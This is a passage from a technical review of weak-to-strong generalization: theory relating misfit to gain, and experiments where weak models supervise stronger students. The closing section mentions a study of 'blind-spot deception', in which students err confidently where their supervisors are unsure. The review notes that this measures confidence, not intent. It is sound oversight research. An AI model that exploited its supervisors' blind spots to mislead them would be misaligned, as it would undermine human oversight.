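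Other recent results fit less well with general pessimism about imitation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a strong model to match a small mathematics expert's predictions on text that the strong model had written. The student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 38.9 to 54.4. It therefore met the stricter standard of outperforming the expert, which scored 51.8. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the student's score fell from 26.3 to 25.9. The paper attributes this drop to the expert's limitations, but a 0.4-point change is weak evidence for that explanation. A modified method scored 56.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 27.0 on IFBench.

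*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) criticizes imitation, much as Somerstep and colleagues do, for making the weak model, or something derived from it, the goal of training. Its method compares the weak model before and after its own training and uses the difference to rescale the strong model's updates. The strong model learns which direction to move in without having to match the weak model's outputs. Awano and Suzuki's student also learns from weak scores without having to match them.

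## What the gain depends on that unlabelled data cannot show

Measuring misfit requires no true labels, so it would be useful to know when misfit determines the gain. Li and Cai work this out for students trained by linear methods.

### The term that misfit leaves out

Write W for the supervisor, S for the student and T for the target, and let D = W − S be the part of the supervisor's function that the student discards. The identity behind Charikar and colleagues' proof holds for any three functions and can be rearranged as

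Gain = Misfit + 2E[S·D] − 2E[T·D]

If the student is the projection of its supervisor onto a linear space, D is perpendicular to everything in that space, including S. The middle term then vanishes:

Gain = Misfit − 2E[T·D]

This is another form of Li and Cai's formula, in which the gain is the squared size of the supervisor's error outside the student's space minus the squared size of the target outside that space. Unlabelled data determine the misfit, but E[T·D] depends on the true labels because it measures how far the discarded part agrees with the target. If the student can represent the target, E[T·D] is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

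Li and Cai give an example in which this term changes the sign of the gain. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The supervisor is 2u + z + v, and the student can learn any combination of u and z. It learns 2u + z and discards v, so the misfit is 1.

| Target | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |

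With the first target, the discarded v was correct, so losing it adds 1 to the error. The second target contains −v, so predicting +v added 4 to the supervisor's error. The student predicts nothing along v, which reduces that contribution to 1.

The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the trained student are identical in both cases. Any method that uses only these cannot distinguish the two targets, so it gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. More unlabelled data would not help. The strong ceiling has an error of 1 for either target, well below the supervisor's, so the student's representation does not cause the problem either.

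A limit on the strong ceiling's error restores some of the value of misfit. If that error is at most A, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Misfit − 2√(A·Misfit) ≤ Gain ≤ Misfit + 2√(A·Misfit)

The gain is therefore certain to be positive if the misfit is more than 4A. In the example, A and the misfit are both 1, so the gain can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the two targets give these two extremes. Li and Cai prove that such intervals can't be narrowed without further assumptions. A has to come from true labels or outside knowledge, because the models' disagreement does not determine it.

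The missing term seems to matter in practice. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on language and vision data, misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Their strong models had a noticeable test loss even after training on true labels, so the target was not realizable. They measured misfit in KL, so the squared-error identity does not apply exactly, but one would expect this result if students discard some correct information. Misfit and gain were closer when they measured both models' errors against the strong ceiling instead of the true labels. For a projection student under squared error, this substitution makes misfit and gain equal whatever the true labels are, so the closer match is little evidence of the gain on the true task.

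A ridge penalty creates the same ambiguity even when the target is realizable, because it can also discard signal. If the penalty makes the student halve every prediction and the supervisor always answers 2, the student answers 1 and the misfit is 1. The gain is then 1 if the true answer is 1, but −1 if the true answer is 2.

### Equal accuracy, unequal value

The supervisors 2u + 2v and 5u + v in an earlier example had the same error but produced students with errors of 1 and 4. This difference was visible in their misfits because the target was realizable. When the target is not realizable, two supervisors can have the same accuracy and misfit but still produce students with different errors.

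Let u, v and z be coin flips again, and let the target be u + v + 2z. One supervisor has only the feature u and predicts u, and the other has only v and predicts v. Each prediction is the best possible fit to the target using that supervisor's feature. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. It learns (u − v + 2z)/6 from the first supervisor and −(u − v + 2z)/6 from the second.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
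|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 0.83 | 4.83 | 0.17 |
| v | 5 | 0.83 | 7.50 | −2.50 |

Neither supervisor has any information about z, but the student's feature ties z to u and v. Learning from u moves the student's coefficient on z in the right direction, but learning from v moves it in the wrong direction. If the target were u + v − 2z, the results in the two rows would swap.

Knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate is not enough to determine the student's error either. Li and Cai prove that, with enough dimensions inside and outside the student's space, the same errors and correlations are compatible with any student error from the ceiling's error to the ceiling's error plus the supervisor's.

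How much of each supervisor's error lies inside the student's space affects how to combine several supervisors. A standard approach chooses the weights that make the averaged labels most accurate. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 10, of which only 0.01 lies inside the student's space, while supervisor B has an error of 1, all of it inside. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate average gives A a weight of 1/11, and the student's error exceeds the ceiling's by 0.83. The best weight for the student is about 0.99 on A. The averaged labels then have an error of 9.8 instead of 0.9, but the student filters out most of it and exceeds the ceiling's error by only 0.01. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two excesses has no upper limit.

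Label accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether to add a supervisor. Suppose the student can represent u but not v. If two supervisors' errors are u + v and u − v, averaging their labels halves the error, but the student still inherits all of u. If the errors are u + v and 2v, adding the second supervisor makes the labels less accurate at any weight but reduces the error the student inherits.

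Some evidence from real models suggests that a supervisor's value to the student differs from its accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports a correlation of −0.85 between the similarity of supervisor and student before training and the improvement from weak-to-strong training. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, so the gap accounted for much of the relationship but not all of it. Li and Cai tested only constructed data, where the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they were more structured. They leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

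### Confirming a gain and choosing a supervisor

Even when misfit equals the gain, it may not show which supervisor to use. For example, a second supervisor, −2u + z − v, could train the earlier student that can learn combinations of u and z. If the target is either u/2 or −u/2, both of which the student can represent, each supervisor has a misfit of 1 and a gain of 1. But if the target is u/2, the first supervisor's student has an error of 3.25 and the second's has an error of 7.25. If the target is −u/2, these errors are reversed.

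For two students S₁ and S₂, the difference in error is

E[S₁²] − E[S₂²] − 2E[T·(S₁ − S₂)]

Choosing between students S₁ and S₂ requires knowing the target's average product with their difference, S₁ − S₂, while confirming a gain requires knowing its average product with the discarded part D. For projection students, S₁ − S₂ lies inside the student's space and D lies outside it, so neither average gives any information about the other.

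Without labels, the safest choice in this example is to average the two supervisors equally. The student's error then exceeds the best achievable by 0.25 for either target, and no label-free rule can guarantee less. Charikar and colleagues' rule of choosing the supervisor with the lowest error minus misfit avoids the problem because it measures that error with true labels. Xue and colleagues' label-free measure still has the problem because it ranks supervisors by their worst-case shortfall.

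Comparing supervisors with one another reveals how their errors differ, but not the errors common to all of them. Those common errors can change the best weights.

### What known training rules resolve

Knowing how the supervisors were trained narrows the range of possible targets. If a supervisor is the exact least-squares fit of the target on known features, its predictions show the part of the target that those features can express. Only the part that no supervisor's features can express remains unknown. In the example with supervisors u and v, the target must contain u + v, but its coefficient on z could be anything.

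Li and Cai define a student's leakage as the part of its function that lies in these hidden directions. Their "leakage law" covers least-squares and ridge supervisors, among others:

- Unlabelled data determine every gain exactly when no student has any leakage.
- They determine the best weights exactly when all students have the same leakage.

The students of u and v have leakages of z/3 and −z/3, so unlabelled data cannot determine the gains or the best weights. In an intermediate case, the supervisors are u + v and u, and the student's features are u + z and v. The students are (u + z)/2 + v and (u + z)/2, each with a leakage of z/2. The target must be u + v + cz for some unknown c. The first supervisor is the better choice for every c, but its gain is c − 1/2, which could be positive or negative.

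These rules have to be exact equations over the whole input distribution. Knowing that a supervisor was trained by ridge regression on a finite sample is weaker information than having such an equation, and nobody has one for a language model.

With at least three supervisors, a statistical assumption can help instead. Suppose each supervisor equals a multiple of the target plus an error that is uncorrelated with the students trained on the other supervisors. Unlabelled data then determine everything needed to choose the weights except one number. Methods that infer reliability from agreement usually assume that supervisors' errors are uncorrelated with one another and with the target. This is not sufficient, because errors that are uncorrelated overall may be correlated in the part that the student learns. Even under the first, stronger assumption, unlabelled data do not determine the gains.

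### The cost in true labels

A modest number of true labels can supply what is missing. With n randomly chosen inputs xᵢ and their labels yᵢ, an unbiased estimate of a projection student's gain is

Misfit − (2/n)·Σ yᵢD(xᵢ)

This resembles ordinary validation, which compares the two models' errors on labelled inputs, except that the misfit comes from unlabelled inputs. In the example with targets u/2 + v and −u/2 − v, suppose the labels have noise of variance 1. With 25 labels, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so if the gain is −1, the estimate will be negative about 99% of the time.

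The number of labels needed to determine the sign grows with the noise variance and with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number needed. Checking many supervisors takes more labels only if they lead to different discarded parts. In Li and Cai's simulations with gains of size 0.25, keeping the chance of any wrong sign at 10% took about 100 to 110 labels when all the discarded parts were the same, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the discarded parts were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

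For choosing weights, the expected excess over the best achievable student error is at most

v²·d/n

where v² bounds the mean squared label at any input, after subtracting a reference prediction if one is available. The number d counts the independent directions in which the students differ, each weighted by how much of it is hidden. It is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however many features the student has. With five supervisors and v² = 1, 400 labels are enough to reduce the expected excess to 0.01. Known training rules can make d smaller, and the assumption about uncorrelated errors reduces it to 1. Li and Cai prove that, apart from constant factors, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

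Many more labels can be needed when the supervisors' students differ only on rare inputs. If they differ on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 labelled inputs has a 37% chance of including none of the inputs on which they differ.

The same true labels could instead train the student directly. Weak supervisors are worth using when true labels are few compared with the number of feature directions that matter for the task, and when some average of the supervisors already produces a good student. In one simulation, the target depended mainly on a few of the student's 50 features. A tuned ridge regression on true labels alone did better than using the supervisors once it had a few dozen labels if the supervisors' training rules were unknown, and a few hundred if they were known.

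### Where linearity matters

The results on weighting supervisors assume squared error and the same linear training method and settings for every supervisor, such as a ridge head with a fixed penalty or training from zero-initialized parameters for a fixed time. Training on a weighted average of two supervisors' labels then produces the same weighted average of their two students, so developers can calculate the effect of any weighting without training again. This no longer holds if they retune the penalty for each set of labels or fine-tune a whole network, unless the network stays close to a linear approximation. Li and Cai leave classification losses such as cross-entropy as an open problem.

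The basic obstacle doesn't depend on linearity. Under squared error, the first identity in this section holds for any supervisor, student and target, including a fully fine-tuned student. Unlabelled data determine the misfit and E[S·D], but E[T·D] still depends on the true labels. It can be estimated from a labelled sample whose labels weren't used to train or select the student.

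## Experiments that train only the last layer

The experiments that test the misfit theorems most closely freeze both models' representations and train only the heads. The student's function class is then known, and for regression it is convex, so any mismatch between misfit and gain must come from the failure of another assumption, such as realizability or unlimited labels.

### Networks with a known target

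Charikar and colleagues began with synthetic regression tasks. A random five-layer network maps eight-dimensional inputs to 16 features, and each task is a random linear function of those features. The supervisor's representation is a two-layer network, and the student's is an eight-layer network. They pretrained both on ten such tasks, with 2,000 examples each, then drew 100 new tasks. For each new task, they trained the supervisor's head on 2,000 true labels and the student's head on the supervisor's labels for 2,000 other inputs. They measured gain and misfit on another 2,000 inputs.

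The gain was almost equal to the misfit across the tasks. This also held when the student had the target's own representation, and when the researchers made both representations by adding random noise to the target network's weights. The supervisor's noise had five times the standard deviation of the student's.

A fully trained linear head on the target's own representation must have equal gain and misfit, so that version is mainly a check that training worked. The other two versions are more informative because they show that a slightly imperfect representation does little harm.

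Gain and misfit also match whenever the student is almost perfect, and a plot of gain against misfit can't distinguish this case from one where the student removes only part of the error.

Charikar and colleagues also tested non-convex heads, applying a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function to the output of each linear head. The gain still matched the misfit for all three. Their theorem does not cover these heads. Xu and colleagues' inequality does, but it implies a match only if its residual is small. An almost perfect student would produce the match with any class of heads, so the result is only weak evidence that Charikar and colleagues' theorem extends beyond convex classes.

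When the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one, the plots were mirror images of the originals. The student did worse than its supervisor by about the misfit. A very accurate supervisor's labels are close to the true labels, so the misfit is roughly the student's own error.

The same reversal occurred when Charikar and colleagues kept the networks in their original roles but cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer student did worse than its two-layer supervisor, by an amount again roughly equal to the misfit. They explain that the simpler network learns a better representation from so little data, and conclude that a model should count as strong based on the quality of its representation. Someone measuring only misfit would not have detected the reversal, because misfit accompanied a gain in one experiment and a loss in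 the other.

### Predicting the properties of molecules

Charikar and colleagues also used real data on the properties of molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. The supervisors were two-layer transformers with hidden sizes from 8 to 96, pretrained for two epochs. The datasets were ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy released or absorbed when a molecule dissolves in water) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water).

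The theorem bounds the student's error by the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The researchers used these experiments to test their rule of choosing the supervisor for which this difference is lowest. The table gives averages over three ways of splitting each dataset.

| Supervisor's hidden size | Lipop: bound | Lipop: student's error | ESOL: bound | ESOL: student's error | FreeSolv: bound | FreeSolv: student's error |
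|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | −0.888 | 1.391 | 1.09 | 4.78 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | −0.245 | 1.523 | 2.91 | 3.84 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | −0.363 | 1.457 | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | −0.302 | 1.658 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.490 | 1.634 | 6.50 | 6.59 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.258 | 1.879 | 4.86 | 7.36 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.008 | 3.440 | 2.98 | 9.51 |
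| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.262 | 3.420 | 6.76 | 10.45 |

The student's error exceeds the supposed upper bound in all 24 cases, and the bound is negative in five of them. The excess equals the misfit minus the gain, so the misfit overestimated the gain every time.

One likely cause is that MolBERT's features do not contain the whole target. When the student is an exact projection onto linear heads, the excess is 2E[T·D], where T is the target and D is the part of the supervisor's function that the student discards. The supervisor learned from true labels, so even the discarded part probably agrees with the target on the whole. This would make the excess positive, as it is here.

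The excess can be as high as 2√(A·Misfit), where A is the strong ceiling's error, so it can be large even if the student's representation is fairly good. For example, the excess in the first ESOL row is 1.391 + 0.888 = 2.28. If the supervisor's error in that row were 1.6, the misfit would be about 2.5, and a ceiling error of 0.52 could account for the whole excess.

The other likely cause is a shortage of labels. MolBERT's representation has 768 features, while FreeSolv has about 640 molecules and ESOL about 1,100. With so few examples, the trained head may be far from the ideal projection. If this adds random scatter with mean square v to the student's predictions, the misfit rises by v and the gain falls by v, so the excess grows by 2v. The excess is smallest on Lipop, which has about 4,200 molecules, but the datasets also measure different quantities on different scales.

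Both causes correspond to error terms in Charikar and colleagues' second theorem. The table doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

### Choosing a supervisor

A bound that is too low can still rank supervisors correctly if it is too low by a similar amount for all of them. On Lipop, the student's error exceeds the bound by only 0.04 to 0.17, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.93. On ESOL, the gap ranges from 1.1 to 3.4 and the correlation falls to 0.64. The rule selects the ESOL supervisor of size 12 over the one of size 24, although the size-12 supervisor's student has more than twice the error. On FreeSolv, the correlation is 0.57.

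The rule picks the best supervisor on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picks the supervisor of size 32, whose student has an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student. However, the error of the size-96 supervisor's student has a standard deviation of 2.3 across the three splits, so the ranking of the leading FreeSolv supervisors is uncertain.

Choosing the largest supervisor would have worked at least as well. It picks the same supervisor on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78. Ranking all eight supervisors by size gives correlations of 0.76 on Lipop and 0.93 on both ESOL and FreeSolv, so the rule ranks them better than size does only on Lipop. Comparing the rule with a ranking by the supervisors' own errors would also show whether subtracting the misfit improves the ranking.

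The rule is also limited in practice because it requires the supervisor's true error. Anyone with labelled test data to measure that error could use the same data to measure each student's error directly. The rule is most useful when the supervisor's error is already known but the labels used to measure it are no longer available.

### Essays and reviews

Charikar and colleagues repeated the experiment on two text-regression tasks. In the first, the models scored essays by English learners on six qualities, such as grammar and vocabulary. The student was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were smaller BERT models of different widths and depths. In the second, the models rated French reviews of public services from 0 to 4. The student was CamemBERT-large, with 335 million parameters, and the supervisors were eight smaller French models. The relationship between gain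 and misfit was broadly the same as in the earlier experiments.

### Classification with a hundred heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their classification version of the theorem. Their student averages the probabilities from k = 100 logistic heads on one frozen representation and is trained to minimize reverse KL divergence. In synthetic tasks like those of Charikar and colleagues, gain and misfit were nearly equal with 2, 10 or 50 classes but differed more with 100. This is consistent with the theorem, whose error term is of order √(c/k) for c classes, which is not small when c equals k.

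The language experiments used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise the medium, large and XL versions. The tasks were yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA) and product reviews (Amazon Polarity). The supervisor's head was trained on true labels for half of the training data, and the supervisor then labelled the other half for the student.

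Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, larger students had a higher misfit and a lower test loss. Accuracy rose or stayed level with student size on every dataset except BoolQ.

Image classifiers followed the same pattern. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, supervised two newer ones, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/8, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The student with higher misfit had lower loss and higher accuracy. On ImageNet, ViT-B/8 exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for the same pair of models with a single head and ordinary cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju leave a systematic comparison of the two training methods to future work.

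These trends are weaker evidence for the theory than they may appear, because there are only three students per language dataset and two per image dataset, and a larger pretrained model would probably have a lower loss for many reasons unrelated to misfit. The rise in misfit also needs an explanation, since adding features to a representation can only lower the misfit of a fully trained student. Either the larger models have different features, not just more of them, or their heads fit the weak labels less completely. The second possibility is realistic because the training objective is not convex and includes a penalty on the weights.

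### Checking realizability

On the real datasets, the misfit exceeded the gain, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested two possible reasons.

They first varied the number of heads, k, testing 1, 10, 50 and 100 with the largest student. The difference between misfit and gain shrank as k grew on every dataset except ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes probably make the error term too large at all four values. But the improvement levelled off, which suggests that most of the remaining difference has another cause.

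They then checked realizability by measuring both models' losses against the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels. With this change, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

The closer match is weak evidence about the gain on the true task, but it supports the view that missing features caused much of the discrepancy. It also suggests that training had brought the students reasonably close to their projections, since a badly trained student would probably have failed the check.

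### Predicting the student's error from representations

Xue and colleagues tested their label-free measure, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which captures what the student's principal features can express and the supervisor's cannot. In each experiment they kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor. This suits the measure because the strong ceiling stays the same, so differences in the student's error come from the supervisor.

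Their first experiment used MolBERT and the same three molecular datasets. The 150 supervisors were two-layer transformers with hidden sizes of 64, 128 or 256, saved after each of 50 epochs of pretraining. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error on all three datasets, with the same settings for each. It also reflected differences between supervisors that hidden size did not explain. Some supervisors of size 64 produced better students than some of size 128, probably because they had trained for longer, and the measure was also lower for them.

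The students' heads had a weight penalty and the supervisors' heads had none. Such a penalty can produce a gain by itself, as in Moniri and Hassani's ridge model, but it does not explain the correlation, because every student had the same penalty.

The second experiment used two sets of moral judgements, Justice and Commonsense. The student was a linear classifier on NV-Embed-v2, a large model that turns text into vectors, and 22 other embedding models acted as supervisors. The theory covers regression with squared error, but the researchers trained with cross-entropy and measured error by counting wrong answers. The measure still correlated strongly with the student's error.

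Some of this correlation could come from tuning, since the researchers tried three values for each of the measure's four settings. To check, they chose the settings using a random half of the supervisors and calculated the correlation on the other half, repeating this 20 times. The rank correlation averaged 0.89 on Justice (standard deviation 0.16) and 0.67 on Commonsense (standard deviation 0.20). Settings chosen on some supervisors therefore carry over to others, though less reliably on Commonsense.

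The supervisors in this experiment range from averaged word vectors to modern embedding models. Their quality varies so much that their own accuracy might also predict the students' errors well. Supervisor accuracy would be a natural baseline, because developers who train a supervisor on true labels can set some of those labels aside to measure it.

The measure can also predict the student's error well without predicting the gain. If the supervisor and student had the same representation and almost no penalty, the measure would be close to zero and the student would do nearly as well as its ceiling. But the student might not improve on the supervisor, which would have the same features.

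### Limits of frozen features

In most of these experiments, the supervisor's and the student's training inputs come from the same distribution. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* covers the case where a misleading correlation is more common in one dataset than in the other. According to its theory, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference in frequency, and experiments on several benchmarks support this. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results substantially.

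Freezing the features also removes much of the influence of the training process. A single linear head with a convex loss has the same minimum loss wherever training starts. If the features can change, the student may learn to represent either the target or the supervisor's mistakes. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the accuracy of the student with the most weak labels rose and then fell during training. A measure computed once from the initial features could not predict this change.

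Mulgund and Pabbaraju's accuracies on the language tasks were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who updated the whole model. This comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the features, because the two studies also used different losses. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest that their reverse-KL objective may have been harder to minimize.

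## Experiments that fine-tune the whole model

When training updates every weight, nobody knows exactly which functions the student can learn, and the set of those functions is generally not convex, so the misfit inequality is not guaranteed to hold. Researchers can still measure how often the student disagrees with its supervisor and compare the results with the theories' predictions.

On tasks with two possible answers, simple counting links disagreement to gain, because exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If the student corrects its supervisor on a fraction c of all inputs and makes new errors on a fraction w, then

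Disagreement = c + w

Gain in accuracy = c − w

The student can therefore gain at most the disagreement, whereas in Charikar and colleagues' theorem for squared error it gains at least the misfit.

### How often students copy their supervisors

Burns and colleagues made the first measurements of this kind in 2023. After plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors on a large share of new inputs, often noticeably larger than the share the supervisors got right. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have copied some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

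In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, and the difference was greatest on inputs the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to copy its supervisor. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's larger students showed the same trend. The projection theory is consistent with both results if larger models have different features or learn a small model's errors more slowly. But the misfit theorems came after Burns and colleagues' measurements, so either explanation is fitted to results that were already known.

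Adding the confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, students agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels they had trained on. On a two-answer task, this means the student corrected more than half of its supervisor's errors. These results don't test the misfit theorem, because the confidence loss is designed to create extra disagreement. The loss also slightly reduced the accuracy of smaller students, presumably because they had less knowledge of their own.

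On the language tasks, stopping training when the student scored best against the true labels raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, compared with training to the end. Choosing the stopping time by agreement with the weak labels gave only about a third of that improvement. Both results are consistent with the early-stopping theories, in which the student learns the target first and its supervisor's errors later.

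### Random and systematic errors

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error in the labels, first with linear heads on frozen features, using science exam questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could copy it exactly, the student improved little. When they instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. They also added random noise to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the noise and kept the systematic errors. The linear theories predict all three results.

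They then compared several kinds of error on the language tasks, keeping the labels as accurate as a real supervisor's. In one version they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and in another they flipped labels at random. The students' results varied widely. Students began to copy the errors on long prompts much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

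In the most direct test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The original question was still in the prompt, so the student had lost no information about the task. The drop is strong evidence that students gain partly because their supervisors' errors are hard to copy. It doesn't show whether the students couldn't represent the errors or just needed longer to learn them.

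### Features that improve during training

Another measurement by Burns and colleagues contradicts the assumption that the representation stays fixed. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear head trained on the original features with true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning on true labels averaged 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new linear head on its features with true labels. This head averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the gap.

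Training on weak labels had therefore made the features better suited to the true task. In the frozen-feature theories, the part of the target that the student can't represent is fixed before training. Here it shrank during training, so a realizability check on the original features could be too pessimistic. The new head was also clearly more accurate than the student trained only on weak labels, so the student's features contained task information that its own answers didn't reflect.

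### Predicting the student's error from activations

In their third experiment, Xue and colleagues tested their overlap measure, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, on fully fine-tuned models. The student was Qwen-7B, and its supervisors were 28 language models with fewer than a billion parameters each. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), product reviews (Amazon Polarity) and reading comprehension (CosmosQA). All models trained for one pass through the data with cross-entropy loss.

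The measure requires a representation for each model. The researchers ran the inputs through each model before fine-tuning, recorded the activations of its layers, normalized them layer by layer and joined them into one vector. They kept only the coordinates with relatively high variance as the principal features. Using only the last layer worked less well, probably because fine-tuning changes many layers.

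The measure correlated strongly with the student's error on all three tasks. Among the smaller supervisors, it predicted this error much better than the size of the activation vector or the number of principal features, which were both poor predictors. The supervisors' own accuracy would have been a more demanding comparison.

The researchers tested two values for the measure's two variance cutoffs, which were equal in this experiment, and seven for each of its two regularization strengths. They reported the best of the 98 combinations for each dataset, so the size of the reported correlations partly reflects choosing settings after seeing the results. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on each dataset, so the correlation was positive for every combination tested. With 28 supervisors, a correlation that high is unlikely to be due to chance, although several of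 the supervisors belong to the same model families.

Xue and colleagues checked whether settings chosen using some supervisors also work for others, but only in their experiment with frozen embedding models. Running the same check on the fully fine-tuned students would make the third experiment a proper test of prediction.

### Ensembles of supervisors and larger students

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 models and of Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. To test their posterior-mean theorem, they used an ensemble of supervisors in place of the average it requires. They fine-tuned several copies of one small model on separate sets of true labels, averaged the copies' log-probabilities, and trained students on the result.

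Students trained on an ensemble's labels had a lower loss than students trained on a single supervisor's, mostly because their predictions varied less between runs. This can be explained without the theorem, since an ensemble's labels are usually more accurate than one model's, and this ensemble had also learned from several times as many true labels.

To separate bias from variance, the researchers repeated the whole procedure many times. On Amazon Polarity they used five separate sets of 10,000 reviews, half for the supervisor and half for the student, with four random seeds each. Bias was much larger than variance, and using larger student models mainly reduced the bias.

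Part of this large bias may come from how the researchers defined it. Every run started from the same pretrained models, so any mistake that originated in pretraining counts as bias. The researchers also measured bias against labels that give one class a probability of 1, so some of that bias comes from ambiguous reviews.

Larger students did not always have lower loss. On Amazon Polarity, Qwen-14B had a higher loss than Qwen-7B when both learned from Qwen-1.8B. Xu and colleagues suggest that an overly capable student reduces the misfit too much, which also reduces the gain. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it is hard to reconcile with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students usually disagree with their supervisors more. Comparing the misfits of the two Qwen students would test the explanation.

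### Ordinary and reverse cross-entropy

Based on their theory, Xu and colleagues also expected reverse cross-entropy to be less sensitive than ordinary cross-entropy to an unsure supervisor. They tested this by shrinking every weak label's distance from 1/2 by the same factor. Ordinary cross-entropy lost accuracy quickly as the labels became less certain, but reverse cross-entropy remained accurate even when the distance had shrunk to a thousandth of its original size.

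This is a successful prediction, because the theory implied the result and the researchers changed only the labels' confidence. But the test is artificial, since shrinking a label from 0.9 to 0.5004 leaves its favoured class and its reliability unchanged, whereas a supervisor that outputs 0.5004 by itself is probably close to guessing. Reverse cross-entropy was also more robust than reverse KL, the loss with the misfit guarantee, so the misfit theorem doesn't explain its robustness.

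With unaltered labels, the better loss depended on the dataset. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. The last column shows a combined loss that uses reverse cross-entropy when the supervisor's confidence is low and ordinary cross-entropy otherwise.

| Dataset | Supervisor and student | Ordinary | Reverse | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 96.45 | 95.93 | 96.75 |
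| CAI-Harmless | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 96.08 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 68.45 | 69.08 | 69.20 |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 |
| Amazon Polarity | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-7B | 95.50 | 96.30 | 96.50 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, ViT-B/8 | 66.68 | 54.63 | 70.03 |

CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF are datasets of preferred and rejected chatbot replies. Across six pairs of models, ordinary cross-entropy did better in five on CAI-Harmless, and reverse cross-entropy did better in all six on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF is much harder, so its weak labels are probably less certain, which would fit the theory. ImageNet doesn't fit this pattern, because reverse cross-entropy did far worse than ordinary cross-entropy there even though AlexNet is often wrong. The theory covers only two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

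The comparison favors the combined loss, because the researchers ran it with four thresholds and reported the best result. This selection could easily account for its 0.05-point lead over ordinary cross-entropy in the second row, but is less likely to explain its lead of about three points for Qwen-14B on HH-RLHF.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor overall and still make confident mistakes on questions where the supervisor gives little guidance. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in Llama models trained on two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies. They trained supervisors by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning from the preferences. They then trained students in the same two ways on the supervisors'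 preferences, which gave four combinations per dataset.

The paper scores each model's confidence in the correct reply from 0 to 1, based on how much more probable that reply is under the model than the rejected one. A student's error counts as a blind-spot error if the student's score is below 0.25 while the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", but the scores measure only confidence, not an intention to deceive.

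The paper also derives a bound from the misfit:

Student's error ≤ (√(supervisor's error) + √misfit)²

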